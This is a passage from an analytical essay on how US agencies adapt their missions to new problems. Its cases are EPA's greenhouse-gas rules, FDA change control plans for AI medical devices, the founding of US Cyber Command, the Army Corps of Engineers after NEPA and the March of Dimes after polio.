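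The strongest evidence that EPA's approach reduced emissions comes from vehicles. According to EPA's annual reports, average emissions from new vehicles fell by a fifth, from 399 grams of carbon dioxide per mile for 2011 models to 319 for 2023 models. EPA's rules did not cause all of this drop, since the Transportation Department regulated the fuel economy of the same vehicles and buyers responded to fuel prices and electric-car subsidies. The evidence from power plants is much weaker. The Clean Power Plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. By 2019, power companies had still reached the plan's 2030 target of a 32 percent cut from 2005 levels, mainly because gas and renewable power had become cheaper.

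The finding lasted only 16 years, and vehicle standards were loosened under one president, tightened under the next and then abolished. Critics can cite this against the approach, but a new statute might not have lasted longer. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which funded a large expansion of clean energy, and in 2025 a new Congress repealed parts of it. A law is harder to undo than a regulation, but neither lasts without political support. The clearest drawback of using the old statute is that judges could, without any vote in Congress, strike down the parts EPA had adapted to the problem.

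### The four questions

EPA classified greenhouse gases as air pollutants, an existing category, and regulated them with existing tools such as tailpipe limits, permits and technology standards. Its measure of success was partly new. The agency still counted tons and grams per mile, but it judged its rules by the worldwide damage from each ton of carbon dioxide, which local air monitors don't record. In its 2009 finding, EPA took into account that greenhouse gases mix globally, the feature that makes the problem new, but its tools could reach only American sources, one category at a time. EPA therefore absorbed the problem into its existing mission but made a real attempt to adapt, unlike the bank supervisors who dealt with systemic risk.

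Culture and practiced skill also explain this case poorly, since EPA reversed itself with much the same staff and the same statute. The reversals followed changes of president, as Krasner would have expected. But whenever EPA did act, it used the same few tools.

The 2026 rescission produced an answer to the fourth question that absorption usually doesn't. EPA dropped the whole problem, not just its global feature, by insisting on the old definition of pollution as something local. An agency can use its familiar categories to conclude that a new problem belongs to somebody else, as well as to claim the problem in a distorted form.

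## The FDA and medical software that keeps learning

EPA applied an old statute to greenhouse gases because Congress did not write a new one. The FDA's statute was also a poor fit for medical software that makers can keep improving with data from new patients, but the agency proposed a remedy and Congress added it to the statute. The FDA had less need to assert its authority here than over the technologies Maor studied, because the legal definition of a medical device already covered software that diagnoses disease.

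### Clearing a fixed product

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI-enabled devices fall in the middle class. Before selling one, a company usually files a premarket notification, or 510(k), which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a similar device already legally on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and a high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices then on the agency's list had come through the 510(k) route.

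The FDA's decision applies to the version of a device that the company submitted. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes a system in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. If a company later changes a 510(k) device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, it must file again and wait for clearance. This process suits a hip implant, which its maker may redesign every few years.

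Suppose a company sells software that flags chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung so that radiologists can read those first. The version the FDA cleared finds 90 percent of collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the other X-rays. The company retrains it each quarter on new X-rays, and one retrained version finds 93 percent but raises false alarms on 14 percent. If a hospital group takes 10,000 chest X-rays a quarter and 200 show a collapsed lung, the new version would flag six more patients with a collapsed lung and 392 more without one. That could be better or worse for patients, depending on how many urgent cases the extra alarms delay, so the FDA has good reason to review the change.

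The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. A company that retrains every quarter would have its next version ready about when the agency cleared the last one. It could file four times a year, but it would probably find it easier to *lock* the software, meaning to stop updating the model. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes the same result in Europe and attributes many manufacturers' choice of a static model to paperwork and cost. New X-ray machines or a different mix of patients can make a locked model gradually less accurate, a problem engineers call *drift*.

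### From a discussion paper to a statute

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing a way to avoid repeated filings. A company would describe its future changes in its first submission, in a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency would review them in advance. The FDA held public meetings on AI in radiology, patients' trust, and transparency, and in January 2021 it included further work on the proposal in an action plan for AI devices.

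Congress added the idea to the device law on December 29, 2022. Under the provision, a company needs no new filing for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also require labeling, performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The provision covers every kind of device, as the FDA told companies in a webinar.

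Congress also limited how far products could depart from what the agency had reviewed. A company that uses a competitor's device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, not with later versions changed under the competitor's plan.

The FDA issued draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and a revised one in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, so a company can use another approach that satisfies the law.

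### What a plan must contain

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- A *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states whether people or software will make the change, and whether every customer will get the same version.
- A *modification protocol* explains how the company will collect data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release updates to users.
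- An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes. These can include better accuracy from retraining on the same kind of data, new sources of input such as another maker's scanner, and sometimes better performance for a particular group of the device's existing patients. The device must keep its intended use. In one of the agency's examples, a plan lets the maker of skin-lesion software extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet stated specifications. The maker would need a new filing to use heat-sensing cameras or to offer the software directly to patients.

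The plan for the collapsed-lung software might set two limits. The share of collapsed lungs the software finds must not fall more than 2 percentage points below that of either the cleared version or the latest release, and false alarms must not exceed 10 percent.

| Version | Collapsed lungs found | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the FDA | 90% | 10% | On sale |
| First quarter | 91% | 9% | Released without a new filing |
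| Second quarter | 93% | 14% | Held back, too many false alarms |
| Third quarter | 89% | 7% | Released without a new filing |
| Fourth quarter | 87% | 5% | Held back, 3 points below the cleared version |

The fourth version is within 2 points of the latest release, so it fails only because the company also compares it with the original. The FDA recommends both comparisons. If the company compared each version only with the latest release, the software could lose 2 points every quarter, pass every test, and find only 74 percent of collapsed lungs after two years.

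When a version fails and the company cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it should record the result and not release that version. A company that departs from its protocol will probably need a new filing, even if the plan lists the change. If a retrained version could also predict a collapsed lung before it happened, the company would need a new filing to claim that ability.

One company has used such a plan for Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. It also had to perform no worse than the earlier version within subgroups of patients.

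### How many devices have a plan

The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues found predetermined change control plans for just 43 of the 794 devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Only 72 percent of those plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, which included how the maker would notify users.

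*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024, with plans for 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. But FDA Law Blog counts 253 AI devices authorized that year. Even if none of the other 85 had a plan, the share would be 11 percent. The two studies agree only if most of Dabek's 43 plans date from 2024 or the researchers counted plans differently. By either count, more than four in five new devices have no plan.

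Dabek and colleagues called this a "missed opportunity" and suspected unidentified barriers. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes a company can foresee when it files, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes as a poor fit for many innovative devices. Many companies may also not intend to retrain their software. Most of this software could keep learning, but according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), AI devices on the market are still generally locked.

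### What happens after approval

The evidence for these devices is limited even before they go on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared through 2023. Only about half had any study details reported, and six had a reported randomized trial. Among devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300.

Samples of that size make a plan's limits hard to check. Suppose the collapsed-lung software truly finds 90 percent of cases. The company would need about 2,000 X-rays with confirmed collapsed lungs to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the usual standard of statistical proof, that the software finds more than 88 percent. Verifying a 2-point limit every quarter would therefore be much harder than writing it into the plan.

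The main finding about devices already on sale is that the FDA has no good way to see how well they perform. Afdideh and colleagues describe a study by Babic and colleagues of the agency's database of adverse events, which held 943 reports about 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Babic and colleagues judged the system "insufficient" for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness, partly because drift does not count as an adverse event. If the collapsed-lung software drifted from finding 90 percent of cases to 80 percent, it would miss 40 patients a quarter in the hospital group instead of 20. Each miss would look like the ordinary error that the FDA accepted when it cleared the device, so only a count of all the cases would reveal the decline.

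Monitoring for drift is technically possible, at least in part. Afdideh and colleagues tested an automated detector on data used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from two hospital systems. With batches of 500 patients or more, it flagged every batch from the second hospital system and raised no false alarms on batches from the first. But it detects only differences in the patients' data, so it would miss a change in how those data relate to the illness.

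The FDA has asked for more monitoring but has not generally required it. If a company has a plan, the August 2025 guidance asks it to describe how it will monitor real-world performance and when it will return to an earlier version, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). *From Bench to Bedside* describes a separate draft from that year that recommended drift monitoring for AI devices more broadly. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure performance in use. Congress has since ordered the agency to report whether it needs more authority to oversee AI devices after deployment. GAO had recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needed and tell Congress.

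### A better-fitting old tool

Critics object that the FDA still reviews only the product, although patients' safety depends on much more, including how clinicians use it. Sara Gerke and colleagues argued in a 2020 article, which the FDA's guidance cites, that regulators need a "system view" of medical AI that includes the people who use it. For example, a more accurate tool could be less safe if radiologists started skimming the X-rays it did not flag, and tests on stored images would not reveal this.

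Supporters can reply that the FDA recognized the mismatch, published a proposal and got a statute from Congress in under four years. Its legal position is stronger than EPA's was with the Tailoring Rule, because a court applying *Loper Bright* will find that the statute itself provides for change control plans.

The supporters are right about the law, but the four questions show how much stayed the same. The FDA called learning software a "device", an old name that fits a program that reads X-rays fairly well. It still relied on review before sale, though reviewers now also judge a company's method for making later versions, which is a real adaptation. It still measured success by whether tests before release showed the software to be safe and effective.

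The FDA accounted for changes to the software but largely left out changes in the hospitals that use it. A plan covers updates that a company makes, but drift can make software less accurate even when nobody has changed it. The agency has therefore adapted an old tool to fit the problem better, and its mission is much the same. A redefined mission would show in daily work, for example if makers regularly reported their devices' accuracy in use and FDA staff were responsible for acting on a decline.

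### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests, fits the device category less well. The FDA had authorized no generative AI device by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist. In March, the agency gave "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to an application from RecovryAI that deals directly with patients.

A company can test X-ray software that gives one of two answers by counting its errors. A chatbot can give an unlimited range of answers and may make up facts. If the company built the chatbot on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without consulting the company. A plan that lists specific, testable changes would be hard to write for such a product.

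In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of these products, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward. The proposed framework sorts them by how independently they act and how serious an error would be, an approach that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports in principle. Patients, health care providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

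The Congressional Research Service notes that some people want the FDA to treat these systems more like health care providers than devices. That would come closer to redefining the agency's mission than change control plans do, because the FDA would be judging something like a practitioner's competence. But states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, so the FDA might have to ask Congress for that authority.

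The FDA has loosened its oversight of some health software through new guidance on wellness products and on programs that advise clinicians. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot in which medical AI can reach patients before its safety has to be shown. This account is secondhand, and the pilot's terms matter a lot. If it is accurate, patients' safety would depend mainly on monitoring after release, where the FDA's tools are weakest.

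## US Cyber Command and cyberspace as a military domain

The FDA adapted one of its tools and kept its mission, but the US military went further when it came to depend on computer networks. Over two decades it built a new command with its own teams, budget and legal powers, although the older armed services still recruit, train and promote the people who serve in it.

### From an exercise to a command

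In June 1997 the Pentagon tested its defenses in a no-notice exercise called Eligible Receiver. NSA staff posed as hostile hackers and got into Defense Department computers with tools publicly available on the internet. Air Force general John Campbell later said that nobody had been in charge of defending the networks, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). In early 1998, real intruders spent weeks inside military systems. Officials first suspected Iraq, with which the United States was close to war, but the hackers were teenagers.

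Until then a small cell on the Joint Staff had handled serious intrusions. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the two events showed that the cell could not cope with a fast-moving crisis. In December 1998 the department created a joint task force for network defense, with Campbell in command. The sense of urgency then faded, and E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* describes the period after the exercise under the heading "Back to sleep". The department kept reorganizing the task force for most of the next decade, and by the mid-2000s one body defended networks while another planned attacks.

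In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread to classified networks. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed the attack two years later in *Foreign Affairs*. He attributed it to a foreign intelligence agency and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command on June 23, 2009, combining the military's bodies for cyber defense and attack. It began operating in 2010 under Strategic Command, which also runs the nuclear forces. Congress authorized its promotion to a full combatant command in 2016. The change took effect in May 2018, and its commander now reports directly to the defense secretary. William Cohen, who was defense secretary during the 1997 exercise, called the command's rise "a convoluted journey" in FCW's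 *The 20-year climb to an elevated CyberCom* (2017).

### What the command has

The command's main force is a set of teams that the Pentagon began building in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) describes four kinds:

- *National mission teams* watch foreign hackers and try to block their attacks on the United States.
- *Combat mission teams* carry out cyber operations for other commands, such as the one responsible for the Pacific.
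- *Protection teams* defend the military's own networks.
- *Support teams* supply analysis and planning to the national and combat teams.

In 2018 the Cyber Mission Force reached its planned size of 133 teams and about 6,200 people. In 2021 Congress voted to give Cyber Command's commander control over the teams' budget, which the military services had previously planned separately. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command.

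The command's legal authority grew in August 2018. Major offensive operations had previously needed a long review by several agencies and often the president's approval. That month, President Trump let the defense secretary approve many of them, and Congress classified secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the stricter rules for covert action.

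The services also created cyber careers. The Army made cyber its own branch in 2014, like infantry and artillery, and the Navy replaced a cryptology specialty with a cyber one in 2023.

### One leader for two organizations

Since 2010 the same officer has led Cyber Command and the NSA. The arrangement began partly because the NSA already had the skills the command needed. The Week's *NSA had cyber-attack authority since 1997* cites a declassified document showing that the defense secretary authorized the agency to develop ways of attacking networks in March 1997, three months before Eligible Receiver. The new command borrowed the NSA's people and equipment and set up its headquarters beside the agency at Fort Meade, Maryland.

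NSA and Cyber Command can have conflicting uses for the same computer. Suppose NSA staff have secretly gained access to a foreign military's mail server and are reading its messages. Cyber Command could use that access to shut the server down, but the foreign military would then find the intrusion and close it. A single leader of both organizations can weigh the two uses and decide quickly. Critics object that this leader may favor one organization and that the two jobs are too big for one person.

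The Record reported that the Trump administration considered ending the arrangement in 2025 but decided against it. Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber matters, said that separate leaders "would create dysfunction". In March 2026 the Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd, an Army general from special operations, to both posts. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that Rudd had a limited background in cyber.

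### How the services first understood cyber

The military took its early names and procedures for cyber from older work. In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff classed attacks on computers as "information operations", a category that also covered psychological and electronic warfare, according to the Hoover Institution's *US Cyber Command's First Decade*. The Pentagon modeled its network alert levels on DEFCON, the scale of readiness for war, and placed the 1998 task force under Space Command.

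The Air Force moved first among the services. It declared cyberspace one of its domains in 2005 and set up a provisional cyber command in November 2006 (Butler, 2013, *Refocusing Cyber Warfare Thought*). A RealClearWorld (2012) essay quotes its civilian head, Michael Wynne, calling cyberspace a domain in which the Air Force "flies and fights", and describes the services as competing over their shares of the fight. Wynne was describing a new task in terms of what Halperin calls the Air Force's organizational essence, flying combat aircraft. The Navy drew on its code-breakers, and in 2010 it named its cyber headquarters Tenth Fleet, after the command that had coordinated the hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. The Army drew mainly on signals and intelligence units.

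These readings had some basis, since code-breakers knew a great deal about foreign networks and signals units ran the Army's own. But each service built a force suited to its existing work, and Cyber Command had to assemble its teams from all of them.

### Is cyberspace a domain?

The US military called land, sea, air and space "dimensions" until 2000, when it began calling them "domains", according to The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*. The Joint Chiefs extended the term to cyberspace in 2004. The Pentagon formally adopted it in 2009 and announced it as policy in its first cyber strategy, published in 2011. The strategy described cyberspace as man-made but as important to the military as the natural domains.

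Martin Libicki, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the best-known objection to calling cyberspace a domain in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012). He argued that the label misleads planners because the owners of a network can change it. An administrator can fix the software flaw that let an intruder in, whereas an army cannot remove a mountain pass that its enemy uses. Security therefore depends mostly on how owners build and maintain their systems, but the word "domain" encourages officers to think about troops, maneuver and superiority. Libicki (2014) added that cyber war was unlikely to be nearly as revolutionary as airpower had been.

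Libicki's point concerns who can redesign the battlefield. Some defenders of the term miss this when they reply that people also need man-made ships and aircraft to use the sea and the air. A more practical reply is that the label makes somebody responsible. US commanders are used to giving each domain forces, a budget and a plan, and in 1997 network defense had none of these. However, the 1998 task force had a commander years before the Joint Chiefs called cyberspace a domain, so that first step did not require the label.

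Cyber Command's operations since 2018 are the best reply to Libicki's objection. Its teams have searched allied governments' networks for Russian and Chinese hackers, and the *Washington Post* reported that around the 2018 midterm elections the command cut off internet access at a Russian company that spread propaganda on social media. No American administrator could have stopped that company by patching a network. Operations against an opponent's systems look like military work, although their effects tend to be temporary. The objection remains strong for defense, which is mostly the job of the people who run the networks.

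### The proposal for a separate cyber service

If cyberspace is a domain like the sea, it seems to need its own military service, like the Navy. In June 2026 Representative Andy Ogles proposed creating one in an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ogles, 2026) begins by calling cyberspace "a distinct operational domain" and compares the new service's role to that of the Coast Guard.

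Other supporters base their case less on the analogy than on personnel problems. Cyber Command directs the teams, but the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each recruit, train and promote the teams' members under their own rules. *Establishing a Cyber Force* (2025), testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, blames this system, not Cyber Command itself, for the military's failure to keep skilled people.

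In November 2025 the Pentagon offered an alternative, a revised plan known as CYBERCOM 2.0. The plan brings the command closer to the services' recruiting and training and sets up three new organizations, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases ‘revised’ plan to boost cyber talent, ‘domain mastery’* (2025). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at FDD, liked the plan's goals but said officials were "tasking the wrong person with it" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can the Latest Plan for CYBERCOM Stave Off Calls*.

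Montgomery also served on a commission that FDD ran with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank. In June 2026 the commission recommended a cyber service of about 20,000 active-duty personnel, 3,500 to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians. That is more than three times as many active-duty members as the whole team force had in 2018. The commission estimated the initial budget at $10 billion to $11 billion. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of up to $20 billion a year to operate a cyber service, almost five times the 2027 request for Cyber Command. Some of that money would presumably replace what the services already spend on their cyber personnel.

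Two former heads of the command, Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone, opposed creating a new cyber service. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service*, they warned of a long transition, a top-heavy bureaucracy and confusion over who would defend the other services' networks. Rudd also urged caution before taking over the command. These officers know the work better than most of their critics, but they aren't neutral, because all three have led the existing structure. The commission wasn't neutral either, because it was assigned to recommend how to organize a new service, not whether to create one.

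In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 13 against Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's amendment to create a Cyber Force under the Army. Ten Republicans and four Democrats opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). Opponents mainly argued that Congress should wait for a National Academies study it had already ordered, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*. The study compares improving the present arrangement with creating a new service, and considers combinations of the two. The committee's bill instead ordered an independent review of whether Cyber Command has the organization and resources it needs. In August, the Congressional Research Service still treated a cyber service as an open question for Congress.

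Joshua Stiefel, a co-chair of the commission and a former congressional staff member, argued that lawmakers had run out of smaller steps and that any further authority for Cyber Command would have to come from the heads of the services. A dispute over pay in October 2026 shows why this is hard. Days before a single bonus scheme for cyber personnel was to begin, with some troops facing pay cuts, the Pentagon let the services keep their old programs for another year (Lawrence 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*).

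### How far the mission changed

| | Cyber Command | The armed services |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | Partly, a "domain" like land or sea | Yes at first, as flying, signals or code-breaking |
| Old tool | Mostly no, since it has specialized teams and new legal powers | Mostly yes, for recruiting, promotion and pay |
| Old measure of success | Partly, the number of fully staffed and trained teams | Yes, readiness for land, sea and air combat |
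| Feature dropped | Partly, that owners can redesign networks | Partly, that the work needs specialists who stay in it for years |

Cyber Command is the clearest mission redefinition among the cases so far. Its staff's core task is hacking and hunting for hackers, and this has not changed through four presidencies. The weakest part of the redefinition is the measure of success. The 2018 milestone was based on whether the teams had enough trained people, which is how the military judges any new unit, and did not show whether networks had become harder to break into.

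But the Pentagon did this by building a new organization, and the existing ones changed much less. An officer who joined the Army's cyber branch as a lieutenant in 2014 would probably be a major today, so officers who made their careers elsewhere will lead the command for some time. The services may adapt further as those majors are promoted.

It was also unusually clear who the victim was, because the Defense Department found intruders in its own computers in both 1998 and 2008. Its officials did not have to be persuaded that the problem was theirs. Cohen, Gates, Congress and Trump then gave strong civilian backing, although scholars of military innovation disagree about how much such pressure matters. Even so, more than 20 years passed between the exercise and the full command. Members of the commission expect that a separate service would need a similar push. They told reporters on a call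 that the order could come from a president or Congress, or follow a national crisis (transcript in FDD, 2026).

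## When agencies change their missions

Undeniable break-ins, civilian pressure, new laws and a separate organization contributed to the rise of Cyber Command. Theories of organizational change differ on which of these usually matters most.

### Five explanations of change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that old organizations rarely change their core features. Customers, investors and courts favor organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions, and fixed routines make both possible. An organization that replaces its purpose or its main technology loses much of that reliability and becomes about as likely to fail as a new one. Industries therefore change mainly when new firms replace old ones. If government works the same way, a new mission will usually need a new agency.

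But the old agency rarely disappears. Zegart notes that almost a third of American businesses operating in 1990 had failed by 1994, whereas lawmakers usually respond to a government failure by adding an agency and keeping the existing ones. Opponents of the new agency also help design it, and can burden it with restrictions from the start.

James Q. Wilson thought existing agencies could change, within limits. Staff accept an innovation that helps them with their core task, as the imaginary restaurant inspectors would welcome a better thermometer. Most other innovations become add-ons that leave the old work as it was. Changing the core task takes an executive who will protect the people doing the new work from everyone else. Wilson thought such executives appeared largely by chance, so he doubted that anyone could build a general theory of innovation.

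Government Executive's *Survival of What Fits* (2005) describes a study of the FBI and CIA after September 2001 that supports Wilson on the first point. Both agencies were secretive enough to resist outside reformers and made the changes they wanted. The changes worked better when they were small, local and close to the agency's traditional mission, as with the FBI's terrorism task forces in its 56 field offices.

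Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) gives civilians a larger role. It compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and argues that armed services left alone keep the methods they know, and that civilian leaders step in when they have lost a war or fear losing the next one. In December 1937 the British minister Thomas Inskip overrode the Royal Air Force's preference for bombers and gave priority to fighters, which defended the country in 1940. On this account, change should follow a failure fairly quickly and come from outside the services.

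Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991), arguing that defeat does not reliably produce innovation and that civilians seldom know enough to direct it. In peacetime, Rosen argued, respected senior officers produce innovation by creating a path to promotion for younger officers who specialize in the new work. The US Navy did this for aviation. After 1926 only trained flyers could command aircraft carriers, so a pilot could hope to become an admiral. This kind of change takes about a generation, because the young specialists have to rise through the ranks. But Congress made the carrier rule, which suggests that civilians did more than Rosen allowed.

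Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) covers federal departments from 1862 to 1928. Politicians found it hard to refuse new powers to officials at the Post Office and the Agriculture Department, who had already built reputations for competence and won support from many different groups. The Interior Department, whose officials had weaker reputations and fewer such ties, gained much less. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) concludes that environmental agencies should court business leaders, hunters and universities as well as environmentalists, but asks whether Carpenter's findings hold today. EPA's experience with greenhouse gases suggests that broad support is much harder to build when the political parties are divided over the problem.

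### The Army Corps of Engineers after 1970

The Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and shipping channels for civilian use. Its core task was construction, so it should have had a hard time accepting the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970. The law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions and publish the results in an *environmental impact statement*, but it does not forbid harmful projects.

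In 1970 the Corps's chief of engineers told all offices to seek wide public participation in planning. In *Can Organizations Change?* (1979), Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber studied how district offices carried out this order and dealt with social and environmental objections. Johnson's MIT thesis, *Future Infrastructure Responsibilities* (1991), summarizes their five cases.

| Project | Outcome |
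|---|---|
| Levee near St. Louis | State and local governments dropped it after years of public meetings |
| Ship channel through a New Orleans neighborhood | Never funded, and sent back for a new study in 1976 |
| Flood control on two creeks north of Berkeley | Residents and environmental groups agreed on a plan, which won approval in 1976 |
| Wastewater treatment near Cleveland | Local leaders chose the least effective option after more than 60 meetings |
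| Flood control on the Snoqualmie River, Washington | Eleven proposals and no agreement after 17 years |

Only one of the five produced an agreed plan with funding. That is a poor record if success means construction, but dropping an unwanted levee may be a good result, and by then the districts were listening to people they had once ignored. Mazmanian and Nienaber concluded that the Corps had changed significantly while most federal agencies had adjusted little. However, it is hard to tell from the case studies whether an agency has changed its views or only given in to opposition.

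*Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews 1985, reprinting a mid-1970s study) compares the Corps with the Soil Conservation Service, which helped farmers protect their land and also built small dams and lined stream channels. Each agency had between 1,000 and 1,200 projects waiting when NEPA passed. By the end of 1971, the Corps had submitted 435 impact statements and the Service 87. The Corps treated the environment as a new objective and asked for money and staff to pursue it. The Service declared that the law "reinforces the mission" it already had, and for at least two years it did not change how it planned water projects.

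The builders changed more readily than the conservation agency, contrary to what one might have expected. The Service's mission seems to have been part of the problem, since its staff could already regard themselves as environmentalists. Agencies may therefore be especially likely to absorb a new problem into their existing mission when it sounds like something they already do.

Andrews attributed the difference mainly to outside pressure. Environmental groups sued the Corps six times in the law's first eight months, and it lost at least eight cases by the end of 1971. In a survey of district engineers that autumn, the 27 percent of responding districts that had faced a lawsuit contained 55 percent of the projects the Corps had canceled, postponed or significantly changed, including every canceled one. Controversial projects attract both lawsuits and changes, so these figures don't show that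 the suits caused the changes. The Service's history is better evidence that lawsuits mattered. Nobody sued it under the law until late 1971. It lost that case in early 1972, and between then and 1974 it rewrote its procedures to match the Corps's, though its traditionalist head of water projects had also retired.

The effect on construction was small at both agencies. About 6 percent of the Corps's authorized projects had changed in substance by late 1971, and more than 60 percent of those changes were postponements. The Service's figures were almost the same. Even the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (1997), which oversees the law, based its judgment that the law was a success on agencies' studying consequences and consulting the public.

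The law also changed who worked at the agencies. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) explains that an agency that must study a dam's effect on fish has to hire fisheries scientists, who tend to care about fish and will argue for them inside the agency. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) found this at the Corps and the Forest Service. This resembles Rosen's mechanism, except that the newcomers already had their own profession and did not get their idea of good work from the engineers.

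The biggest change in the Army Corps of Engineers' daily work came from another law. In 1972 Congress made the Corps responsible for permits to fill in wetlands and waterways, and the number of permits it handled grew from a few thousand a year to tens of thousands. A Corps leader interviewed for its *Engineer Memoirs* doubted that the Corps would ever have asked for the job. By 2002, according to the National Academies, the Corps was calling environmental stewardship a central part of its mission.

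Some people doubted that the Army Corps of Engineers had really changed. One veteran recalled in a Corps memoir that the main effect of environmental impact statements was to slow planning and multiply lawsuits. According to Grist's summary, a 2000 *Washington Post* series found that the Corps often justified projects with questionable technical studies. In *Federal Environmental Restoration Initiatives* (2000), Glennon and Thorson asked whether the Corps's restoration work was a real shift or business as usual under a popular slogan. They describe how even restoration can turn into construction. Agencies put logs, boulders and concrete blocks into damaged streams to create fish habitat, but a study they cite found that the spring runoff usually washes these structures away. Changing how people use the surrounding land can be cheaper and work better, but it doesn't involve construction.

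The Corps therefore acquired new tasks, staff and tools, but its building program still measured success by whether a project's economic benefits exceeded its costs. This partial mission redefinition contradicts Hannan and Freeman's expectation that such a change would require a new organization. It also complicates Carpenter's theory, because the outside groups that moved the Corps to change were mostly its opponents.

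Some of the change may not last. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (2025) replaced the agency's environmental-review regulations for permits with a new rule. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the rule unlawfully weakens public comment. Andrews found that review by outsiders who could sue did more than anything else to make agencies comply, so a weaker public role could reduce compliance considerably.

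### The polio charity

According to *The March of Dimes Foundation*, Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had paralyzed, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. The charity paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. In April 1955 a huge field trial showed that Salk's vaccine worked, and within a few years polio was becoming rare in the United States. The foundation had thousands of volunteers and a famous annual appeal, but its purpose was shrinking.

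The sociologist David Sills studied those volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation had announced what it would do next. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* sums up the question as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done. Sills found that many were attached to the organization and its way of working as well as to the fight against polio, and he expected it to take up another cause. Predictions made before the outcome is known are unusual in this literature. In 1958 the foundation extended its work to birth defects and arthritis, and it later concentrated on birth defects. The charity, now called the March of Dimes, says its mission has since widened to the health of mothers and babies generally.

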